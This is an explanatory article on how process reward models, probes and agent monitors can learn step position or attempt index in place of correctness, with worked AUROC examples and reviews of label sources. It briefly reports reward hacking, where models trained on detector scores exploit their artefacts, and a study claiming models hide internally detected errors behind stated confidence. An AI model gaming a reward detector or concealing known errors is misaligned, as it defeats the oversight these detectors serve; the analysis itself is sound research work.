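# Spurious Correlates in Process Supervision: When a Detector Learns Position or Attempt Index Instead of the Intended Concept

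## Process supervision and the detectors trained on it

Process supervision trains or judges an AI system using labels on the intermediate steps of its work, not only on its final result. Developers most often use the labels to train a second model, called a detector, which scores new steps for some property, such as whether a line of a proof is correct or whether a software agent's latest action was a mistake. They use detectors to pick the best of several answers, reward a language model during training, and flag runs that a person should read.

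A detector learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be the property its makers intended. For example, if most wrong steps in the training data come near the end of a solution, a model that scores late steps as wrong will do well on similar data, even if it would give the same scores to gibberish in the same positions. This link between position and error is called a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations affect every kind of machine learning, but they arise easily with step labels because every step has a position in a sequence, and the people or programs that assign the labels follow rules that depend on the sequence.

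### Traces, steps and labels

A trace is the full record of one attempt at a task, divided into steps. For a mathematics problem, it is the written solution. For an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a browser, it is the series of actions and their results. The division into steps can be crude. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) splits solutions at every blank line for its experiments. A prefix is the trace up to and including a given step.

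Suppose a language model is asked how many rolls are left after a baker fills 6 boxes with 12 rolls each and then sells 15 rolls. The right answer is 57. The model might write the four steps below. The last column shows invented counts of how often another model reaches 57 when it continues from that step.

| Step | Text | Follows from what precedes? | Trace free of error so far? | Continuations reaching 57, of 8 |
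| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The boxes hold 6 × 12 rolls. | yes | yes | 8 |
| 2 | 6 × 12 = 74. | no | no | 3 |
| 3 | 74 − 15 = 59. | yes | no | 1 |
| 4 | The answer is 59. | yes | no | 0 |

Outcome supervision gives the whole trace one label, here "wrong", because the final answer is 59 instead of 57. If there is an answer key, a computer can assign this label with almost no effort. But outcome supervision also rewards lucky answers. If the model had written 6 × 12 = 74 and then 74 − 15 = 57, the two mistakes would have cancelled and the trace would have been labelled "right". Process supervision labels each step, so it locates the mistake at step 2.

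Process supervision does not always outperform outcome supervision. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two led to similar final performance on grade-school math problems, according to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Lightman's team at OpenAI found that process supervision performed much better.

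### What detectors read and return

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and its solution and returns a score for each step. In the version by Lightman and colleagues, the score is the predicted probability that the step is correct. The model makes this prediction after the step's last token (a word or word fragment), and a single pass over the text yields all the scores. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities. Scores of 0.98, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 for the baker's trace would give about 0.10. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used the lowest step score, here 0.2. Under either rule, an extra step can lower a solution's score but never raise it, so length can affect the ranking regardless of what the detector has learned. Some newer PRMs are text generators. The one in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) writes out its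 reasoning before it labels the steps.

The most common use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, in which a language model produces N solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the large PRM of Lightman and colleagues picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on quite different datasets, as the paper acknowledges, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that varied only the form of supervision.

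A PRM can also supply the reward for training another model. Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school maths set GSM8K by rewarding it after every step. A flaw in the detector matters more here than in best-of-N selection, because the model in training can learn to produce whatever the detector scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic artefacts in them without reasoning any better, which is known as reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) report rapid reward hacking with a PRM trained on human labels, and less frequent and milder cases with one trained without them.

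A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, trained on the internal activations of a frozen model, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. It outputs the probability that some property holds, for instance that the answer in progress will be wrong. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. PRMs can closely resemble probes. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a PRM by placing a small classification layer on the activations at the end of each step, but it is not a probe because training also changed the underlying network.

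Monitors score the records of agent runs, including tool calls and their results, for failure or misconduct, either per action or per run. People then review the runs that score above some threshold. Labels are harder to obtain than in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that whether a single action was correct is not clear-cut, and that developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Agents also retry, so the data may include a first, second and fifth attempt at the same task.

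Safety classifiers take a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and return the probability that it is harmful. The surrounding system uses that probability to decide whether to block the text or pass it to a reviewer. These classifiers usually score whole texts rather than individual steps, but they belong in the same family because their harmful and harmless training examples often come from different collections, which may differ in format and wording as well as in harm.

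### Three sources of step labels, and a newer one

Large-scale process supervision began with human annotation. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step of solutions written by a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as those that were valid but unhelpful. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

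Two decisions shaped the dataset. First, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly even though they reached a wrong answer, because it expected the detector to learn most from these. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct. Second, in the main phase of collection, labelers stopped at the first negative step of each solution. There is a good case for this, because it is unclear what "correct" should mean for a step like step 3 in the baker's trace, which subtracts properly from a wrong number. But the rule also means that a negative label can appear only on the last labeled step.

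Rollout labels come from sampling instead of a human annotator. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model, the completer, finish it N times. If k of the N continuations reach the known answer, the step's soft label is k/N, and its hard label is 1 if k is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. With the invented counts above, step 2 gets a soft label of 3/8 and a hard label of 1, even though it contains the mistake. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using N = 8.

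To check these labels, the team annotated 160 steps by hand and reports 86% agreement for hard labels. The sample is small and comes from easy grade-school problems. They measured this agreement with a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, but produced the actual dataset with a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8. Agreement also fell as N grew beyond 4, which simple probability explains. If each continuation from a faulty step has a 10% chance of reaching the answer, the hard label is 1 about 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

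The third source is another language model, which reads the solution and judges each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three by training PRMs on each and testing them on ProcessBench, a benchmark where the detector must identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. The F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with errors against accuracy on error-free ones.

| Label source | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
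| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | the same 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Detectors trained on human labels were best at finding errors and used the least data, but those labels covered different solutions, so only the rollout and judge-model labels can be compared directly. The order reverses on best-of-8 selection. The differences there are about a point, and a majority vote (66.2) beats all three, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself, but it is what one would expect if rollout labels teach a detector to predict the final answer more than to find mistakes. About 40% of the data remained when the team kept only solutions on which the rollouts and the judge model agreed about where the error was.

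Recent work has not settled on one source of step labels, and the newest source is a proof checker. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a Claude model write each sentence of a proof together with a matching line for Lean, a program that automatically checks formal proofs. They labelled the step with the first failing line, and every step after it, "incorrect". These labels can be wrong, because a formal line can fail even when the mathematics is sound. When another model reread 47 proofs labelled incorrect, it found no error in 20. The team then discarded the types of failure most responsible for wrong labels, but in the two largest types that remained, the rereading model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A detector trained on the filtered labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. It lost by 8.1 points on the fifth, ProcessBench, where the solutions resemble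 those in PRM800K and the labels follow a more lenient rule about missing justifications.

Others use fewer step labels or none. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train on a fifth of PRM800K and add a larger set of traces labelled only as right or wrong on the outcome. Jia and colleagues use the *Math-Shepherd* traces but replace the rollout labels with the correctness of the final answer. In their first attempts, the detector gave meaningful scores only at the last step of each trace. Gadetsky and colleagues use the PRM800K traces without the human labels. They rely on the probabilities a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step, which amounts to using a judging model without the written verdict. When the model scored several traces together, the total could be spuriously high if every trace was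 marked as having its first error at the same step number, regardless of where the real errors were, so they had to correct for this.

The two oldest public datasets are still used in 2026, sometimes without their labels. Removing the labels does not change which traces were selected, so PRM800K still consists mainly of persuasive wrong solutions.

### A correct step and a promising one

The three label sources measure different things. Humans and judging models assess whether a step is right, whereas a rollout label estimates the value of the prefix, which is the probability that a particular completer will reach the right answer from there. Zhang and colleagues stress this difference and attribute much of the weakness of rollout-trained PRMs to it. A sound first step on a very hard problem may have a value near zero, while a blunder may have a value near one if any competent model would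 correct it. Value also depends on the completer, so a stronger completer gives the same step a different label. In a sound solution, value tends to rise towards the end, when less remains to go wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that the literature uses "process reward model" for detectors trained on either kind of label.

Even "correct" can mean different things once a trace contains an error. Jia and colleagues label prefixes rather than individual steps. Their main definition ignores self-correction, so once a prefix contains an error, it and every longer prefix count as incorrect. Gan and colleagues object that current reasoning models often catch their own mistakes. For each step, their detector therefore estimates the probability that it breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs broken reasoning. If step 3 of the baker's trace had read "wait, 6 × 12 is 72, so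 57 are left", Gan and colleagues' label would return to valid, and the rollout count would rise to 8 of 8. An annotator following the PRM800K rule would have stopped before step 3.

### Measuring a detector, and what can mislead the measure

A common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Here are five steps from five different traces, where "positive" means that the step is wrong:

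| Item | Label | Detector's score | Position in its trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 6 |
| B | correct | 0.7 | 5 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 | 4 |
| D | correct | 0.3 | 2 |
| E | correct | 0.2 | 1 |

Two wrong steps (A and C) and three correct steps (B, D and E) make six pairs of one wrong and one correct step. A outscores all three correct steps, and C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Ranking the same steps by position, with later steps treated as more suspect, gives the same order and therefore the same AUROC, without using the text of any step.

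Position is a nuisance variable here because it correlates with the label but is not the concept the detector is meant to learn. Length, attempt index (whether a trace is the first, second or third try at its task) and source dataset can also be nuisance variables. If the correlation comes from how people collected or labelled the data, it is a label artefact and may vanish in data gathered differently.

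In the classic case, from medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861, and a network could tell the two hospitals' images apart almost without error. The pneumonia detector trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

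## How labels come to carry position and attempt index

The way step labels are produced can make them depend on an item's place in its sequence. This happens when annotators stop at the first mistake, or when an agent stops retrying once it succeeds. The item's place is then a clue to its label, as the hospital was in the pneumonia data.

Position can be counted from the start ("step 4" or "attempt 2") or from the end ("the last step" or "the last attempt"). A detector that reads a trace from left to right can always count from the start, but it can tell how far it is from the end only if it can guess from the text how much is still to come. A model that reads the finished record can count from either end.

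### Annotation that stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first incorrect step, partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple. Under this rule, both forms of supervision convey that every step of a correct solution is right, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. It also kept the cost of human labelling similar for the two.

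Automatic labelling often follows the same convention. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, prompts a language model for the index of the earliest bad step, or −1 if there is none. Some training losses also build in this convention. In the loss Gadetsky and colleagues give for supervised PRMs, each step before the first error contributes the log-probability of "correct", the erroneous step contributes the log-probability of "incorrect", and later steps contribute nothing.

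Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, say that traces are usually ended at their first error, which puts the only negative label on the last step. Their test data, a subset of PRM800K, contain 150 questions, 1,152 steps and 129 errors, with an average of 7.7 steps per solution. That average implies one solution per question, so if every trace ends at its first error, 129 of the 150 traces (86%) end on an error.

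A rule that labels every last step wrong and every other step correct would find all 129 errors and raise 21 false alarms. Each wrong step would rank above the 1,002 correct steps that are not last and tie with the 21 that are, which gives an AUROC of (1,002 + 10.5) / 1,023, or 0.99. The rule would classify 98% of the steps correctly, compared with 79% for the 72-billion-parameter judging model that Ye and colleagues tested. That model could not have used the rule, because it judged each step from the preceding ones alone. A detector that reads whole traces could use it, as could a detector that reads whole agent runs if the record ends at the failure.

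By contrast, a step's position counted from the start does not predict errors if every step has the same chance of being wrong. Ye and colleagues note that the position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution. Among the steps that annotators reach, errors are therefore equally common at step 2 and step 9.

The selection of traces can change that. Most solutions in PRM800K have a wrong final answer, so they must contain a mistake. Suppose these solutions all have eight steps and that, before selection, the model had a 10% chance of erring at each step. If the first t − 1 steps are correct, at least one of the remaining 9 − t must be wrong, and the probability that step t is wrong is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9^(9−t)). This is 0.18 at step 1, 0.29 at step 5 and 1 at step 8. Real solutions vary in length, which weakens the pattern, but a left-to-right detector could still learn that an error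 becomes more likely the longer a solution goes without one.

### Labels that cannot return to "correct"

Other datasets also label the steps after the first error, with each label applying to the whole prefix up to that step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They then labelled all earlier steps "correct" and the marked step and everything after it "incorrect". Annotations of 1,560 solutions became 9,856 step labels, so each human judgement supplied about six labels on average.

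Jia and colleagues also label prefixes this way and call the underlying property error monotonicity. If y_t is 1 when the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise, then y_(t+1) ≥ y_t.

Position therefore predicts the label by definition, even when annotators are careful. In unselected eight-step traces with a 10% chance of a new error at each step, the share of prefixes that contain an error at step t is 1 − 0.9^t, which is 10% at step 1, 34% at step 4 and 57% at step 8. Ranking the prefixes by step number alone gives an AUROC of about 0.69. If annotators had stopped at the first error in the same traces, the step number would have given 0.5.

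Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Longer prefixes contain errors more often, so position is a fair clue to whether the argument so far is sound, but a poor one to whether the latest step is a mistake. People who use a PRM to find mistakes may read the score as a judgment of the latest step.

Self-correction complicates the definition. Jia and colleagues suggest replacing each prefix with a graph of the claims still in force. A step that retracts an earlier claim would delete it from the graph, so the label could return to "correct" after a repair. This is a conceptual extension, since they trained their detector on ordinary sequential traces.

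The marked step can also come later than the real mistake. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a bad step can look acceptable given the steps before it, and the trouble may show only when a later step depends on it. They prove that checking each step against its predecessors is not enough to find the earliest sign of trouble in every trace. In an example from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a proof needs a number larger than an arbitrary bound N but starts by trying n = 1. The formal check fails only at step 4, where the proof tries to establish the bound. Steps 4 and 5 therefore get the "incorrect" labels, even though the choice that made the attempt fail came earlier.

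Detectors may inherit these conventions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their detector on stricter labels than ProcessBench's, which do not count some missing justifications as errors. Over three training checkpoints, the number of flags the detector placed before the benchmark's reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers say the trend fits the difference in labelling rules but does not isolate its effect, since only the last two checkpoints share training data.

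### One final label copied to every step

The easiest way to label steps is to copy the final result to each one. If the answer is wrong, every step is labeled wrong, including the sound ones before the mistake. Position can't predict the label within a single trace, because all its steps have the same label, but it can across traces if wrong solutions are longer. Suppose right solutions have five steps and wrong ones have ten. Half of the steps in wrong solutions come after step 5, so they outrank every step in the right solutions. The other half have the same positions as the steps in right solutions, so they rank higher in half of their comparisons, counting each tie as half. Step number alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

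Some methods do this less literally, by summing or averaging the step scores and training the total to match the outcome. Jia and colleagues call this uniform assignment. Their own method has a setting that controls how evenly the steps share the credit or blame. As they spread the credit or blame more evenly, their detector got worse on GSM8K, where few steps are wrong, and better on two harder datasets with many wrong steps. They attribute the drop on GSM8K to false alarms on correct steps in traces that later fail.

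Jia and colleagues' first attempts failed because the detector attributed the whole error to one step. They scored each trace by the highest error probability of any prefix, so the training objective did not specify which prefix should get the high probability. The last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the outcome, so the detector learned to put the high probability there. On 1,024 wrong traces, the average predicted error probability stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. During training, the detector's F1 score on the MATH part of ProcessBench improved and then collapsed. The detector may still have been using the text, since Jia and colleagues describe it as having turned into an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished solution.

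### Noise in rollout labels

Rollout labels do not depend on where an annotator stops, but they contain noise that varies with position. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for a wrong step labelled correct because a continuation repairs it, and "false negative" for a correct step labelled wrong because its continuations fail.

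In their examples, both kinds of mistake carry over into a trained detector. One solution factorises 10,101 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23.

Such mistakes are common. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set, using seven models, and found agreement of only 61% to 67%. *Math-Shepherd* reported 86% agreement, but on easier problems.

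To reduce false positives, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful continuation and discount it if it explicitly corrected the step. With one of the two least accurate models, agreement rose from 61% to 68% or 71%, depending on the judge. PRMs trained on the corrected labels averaged an F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. The team then used the detector's predictions to replace labels that strongly conflicted with them and retrained the detector, which raised the F1 to 57.4. This last stage assumes that the label is usually wrong when such a conflict occurs. If the detector had already learned a pattern in position, replacing the labels could add that pattern to them.

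A step's position can affect its label even when the step is correct. Suppose a completing model continues a correct eight-step solution to a hard problem and gets each remaining step right with probability 0.6. A continuation succeeds with probability 0.6^7, or about 0.03, after step 1, and with probability 0.6 after step 7. With eight continuations, the hard label is positive about 20% of the time at step 1 and more than 99% of the time at step 7. In wrong solutions the bias probably favors early steps, since an early mistake leaves more room for a repair. Which effect dominates depends on the mix of problems and on how well the completing model corrects itself.

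Sometimes the labeling rule itself depends on position. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests and scores each step with eight rollouts. The first step is positive if it scores at least 0.5. A later step is positive if its score compares well enough with that of the prefix before it, unless that prefix scored zero. A score of 3/8 is therefore negative at step 1, but positive at step 2 if step 1 scored 2/8. The paper also considers a stricter setting that accepts only improvements, so any step after a perfect 8/8 must be negative. The team corrected 46 of the 450 step labels it checked by hand.

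### Step types and separate datasets

Step type can also predict the label. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM on pairs of one preferred and one rejected step, for a system that searches for documents before it answers. Answer steps make up 37.7% of the preferred steps and 21.7% of the rejected ones. Explicit reasoning steps make up 0.4% and 4.2%, and searches account for the rest. Ranking answers above searches and searches above reasoning would give an AUROC of about 0.59 without using the content of the steps. Because answers usually come at the end of a trace, step type also partly indicates position.

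Label quality varies with step type as well. *PRO-Step* uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between its labels and those of a frontier model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. If the labels on reasoning steps are close to noise, the content of those steps can barely predict them, and recognising the step type is more useful to a detector.

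The link between label and nuisance variable is complete when each class comes from its own dataset, as often happens with safety classifiers.

### Retries that stop at success

Attempt index becomes predictive through selection. In a hypothetical example, an agent faces 1,000 problems. Its chance of success on each attempt is 0.8 for half of the problems and 0.2 for the other half. It gets at most three attempts at each problem and stops as soon as it succeeds. It learns nothing between attempts, and the problems do not change.

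| Attempt | Easy problems tried | Easy solved | Hard problems tried | Hard solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 500/1,000 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 400 | 80 | 160/500 = 0.32 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 320 | 64 | 80/340 = 0.24 |

The success rate halves because the easy problems leave the pool sooner. Within each group it stays at 0.8 or 0.2 throughout.

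The 1,840 attempts include 740 successes and 1,100 failures, which make 814,000 pairs of one success and one failure. Suppose a detector ranks attempts by index alone, treating later ones as more likely to have failed. It correctly orders the 500 successes at attempt 1 against the 600 failures at attempts 2 and 3, which gives 300,000 pairs, and the 160 successes at attempt 2 against the 260 failures at attempt 3, which adds 41,600. Another 325,200 pairs are ties because both attempts have the same index, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (341,600 + 162,600) / 814,000, or about 0.62.

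Whether an attempt is the last one for its problem predicts success much better than attempt index does. Every success is a last attempt, because the agent stops there. Of the 1,100 failures, 840 led to another attempt and 260 used up the limit. A rule that predicts success for every last attempt ranks each success above the 840 and level with the 260. Ties count half, so its AUROC is (840 + 130) / 1,100, or about 0.88. A last attempt before the third must be a success, and a rule that also uses this fact reaches 0.99.

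These two clues have different causes. Stopping at success is enough to make the last-attempt rule work, but attempt index is informative only if problems also differ in difficulty. If the agent solved every problem with probability 0.5, attempt index would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while the last-attempt rule would still score 0.93. Only a detector that sees the whole record can use the last-attempt clue directly, because a monitor that scores attempts as they happen cannot tell whether another will follow.

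Real retry data look similar. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested an agent on 75 Python bug-fixing tasks, with several first attempts at each. Of the 449 first attempts, 268 (60%) passed. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the 181 failures. All the failures came from 52 tasks, so the other 23 had no retries. On these counts, attempt index alone gives an AUROC of about 0.62 and the last-attempt rule about 0.79. The study did not train a detector on these attempts.

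There seems to be no published case of a trained detector learning attempt index, so for now the danger rests on this arithmetic. The nearest finding comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which researchers inserted concepts into a language model's activations and asked the model whether it detected anything. The model reported detections slightly more often in higher-numbered trials, and the label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report apples. The experiment had no step labels or stopping rule, so it shows only that a trial number in the prompt can change a model's answer.

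Researchers can avoid selecting on failure by constructing the failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. The team altered correct calls by a fixed rule so that all models faced the same failures. Collecting each model's own mistakes would have given every model a different test, since larger models make rarer and harder mistakes. The comparison is cleaner with constructed mistakes, but they may not resemble the ones agents actually make.

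### Why training rewards the nuisance variable

Most PRMs learn by minimising cross-entropy. For an item with label y (1 or 0) and detector output r, the loss is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. If the detector cannot tell a group of items apart, and a share p of them have label 1, the average loss on the group is −[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)], which is smallest when r = p. A detector that can use only a nuisance variable z therefore minimises its loss by returning p(y|z), the frequency of the label at that value of z, and one that can use only the concept c does so by returning p(y|c).

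With base-2 logarithms, the lowest average loss from z alone is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), the uncertainty in the label that remains once z is known. Compared with ignoring the input, using z lowers the loss by H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is the mutual information I(Y;Z). Using the concept c lowers it by I(Y;C). If these two reductions are equal, p(y|z) and p(y|c) have the same average loss, and nothing in the loss identifies c as the intended variable.

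In the retry example, a detector that ignores its input should give every attempt a 40% chance of success, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. Knowing the attempt index lowers the loss to 0.93 bits, and knowing whether the attempt is the last lowers it to 0.45.

Often a detector can use both variables. The joint gain is I(Y;C) + I(Y;Z|C), where the second term is what z adds once c is known. If the labels report the concept exactly and the detector reads the concept perfectly, this term is zero and training has no reason to favour position. There are two ways for it to be positive:

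- The labels may contain errors that vary with position, as rollout labels do. Even a perfect reader of the concept then lowers its loss by using position.
- The detector may read the concept imperfectly, which is certain early in training and common later. Position then makes up for some of what it misses.

The second case also affects the order in which a detector learns. A simple detector might compute r = σ(a·c + b·z), where σ turns any number into a probability, c is the detector's current reading of the concept, and z is position. If c and z are coded as +1 or −1, half the labels y are positive, and both weights start at zero, then every output starts at 0.5. The first training step changes a in proportion to the average of (y − r)c, which equals the rate at which c agrees with the label, minus 0.5. The same holds for b and z. If the reading of the concept agrees with the label 70%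 of the time and position agrees 90% of the time, the first changes are proportional to 0.2 and 0.4, so the weight on position initially grows twice as fast. As it grows, y − r shrinks on the items where position agrees with the label, which leaves less error to strengthen the weight on the concept.

This argument does not show that any particular detector relies on position. A large pretrained model may detect the concept well from the start of training, and varied training data weaken the correlation between z and the label.

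### Position in the text and in the activations

The nuisance variable matters only if the detector's input reveals it. Step number is easy to recover when the steps are numbered or separated by blank lines. Attempt index is often just as easy to recover. The standard agent set-up in *Feedback That Backfires* keeps the failed call and its error message in the transcript. In some conditions of the bug-fixing study, the retry received the earlier transcript or a written lesson from it, which no first attempt would contain.

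Activations also contain information about position in a reasoning trace. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, collected one reasoning trace for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part from a single token's activations. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, on a middle layer of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time and was off by about one part on average. The best probes on two smaller models were right about 30% of the time. Predictions tended to be most certain near the beginning and end of a trace.

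These probes predict relative position, which depends on how much text is still to come. A left-to-right detector may therefore have some information about whether a step is nearly the last, even though it has no access to later text. But Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probes may reflect token position and trace length as well as real progress through the problem. When they tested the probes on traces longer than any in training, the Qwen3-4B probe fell to 21.2%, which suggests that it had partly learned how far along a typical trace is after a given number of tokens.

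Their second experiment suggests that content contributes something to progress estimates. They fine-tuned the models to write these estimates while reasoning. On mathematics problems, the best version was off by 16 percentage points on average, which beat estimates based on token position and typical length. But the progress markers in the training text came at fairly regular intervals, so a model could take a shortcut by extrapolating from the previous ones. To discourage this, the team hid up to half of the earlier markers during training, and the estimates improved in most settings.

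Error-detection probes use the same kind of activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), one such probe scored 0.429 at locating failures, while a rule based on length scored 0.446.

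## Three readings of a high detector score

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* also tested a probe on an easier task, predicting whether a trace's final answer is right, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81.

People interpret a high detector score in three ways. Some conclude that the detector learned the intended concept, in this case correctness. Others suspect that it learned a nuisance variable that correlates with the label. Still others argue that a detector that predicts well is useful whichever it learned.

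### The detector learned the concept

The argument for this reading is that a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot check a calculation itself. If it predicts correctness on problems outside its training set, the underlying model has probably already computed something closely related to correctness.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, make this case for reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer and often reach an answer, express doubt about it and try again. (This is not the Zhang group that compared label sources.) The team split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and began a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". A second language model extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the known correct answer. The team merged any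 chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one, then trained a small probe on the activations at each chunk's last token.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, yielded 6,259 training chunks on 1,000 MATH problems and 3,380 test chunks on 491 others. The table shows the AUROC on MATH and three other datasets. AIME is a harder mathematics competition with only 30 test problems, and KnowLogic consists of logic puzzles.

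| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A label artefact peculiar to GSM8K would be unlikely to transfer to MATH this well. But both datasets use the same chunking rule, judging model and reasoning model, so an artefact of that set-up could transfer. A probe that detects problem difficulty could also transfer. Each problem contributes about six chunks, and a probe that ranked chunks from easy problems above chunks from hard ones would usually be right.

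The team ruled out one simple alternative, that the probe was using only the chunk's position. They used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked reliable, and compared this with stopping after a fixed number of chunks. At similar trace lengths, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, and the fixed rule gave about 82.5%.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. They trained linear probes to predict whether a trace's final answer was wrong, using one trace for each of 100 MATH problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.953. AUROCs for the five models tested this way ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at an average of 4.87 out of 5 on traces with right answers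 and 4.55 on those with wrong answers.

The signal seemed to appear early. Using only the activations at the end of the first step, the probe scored 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840), while a text classifier using the words of that step scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap of 0.197 as information the model has but conceals in its writing.

That gap is weak evidence of concealment. The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to the text classifier's score. The paper lists the sample as 89 traces in one table and 200 in another. More importantly, the model has processed the problem by the end of the first step, so its activations can reflect the problem's difficulty, whereas the classifier was given only the text of that step. The size of the gap also depends on which text classifier is used. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*,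 a classifier with eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model backtracks, scored 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. Each model had both right and wrong traces for between 13 and 24 problems. In all four standard models, wrong traces got higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In a reasoning model, right traces got higher error scores, but with 14 problems the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.447). *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that this control used the full-trace probe, so it does not cover the first-step result.

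Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct errors. Shifting activations away from the "error" direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending in activations from a correct trace cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero. One variant raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but those percentages are consistent with 5 and 7 correct answers on a set of only 15 problems. The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal.

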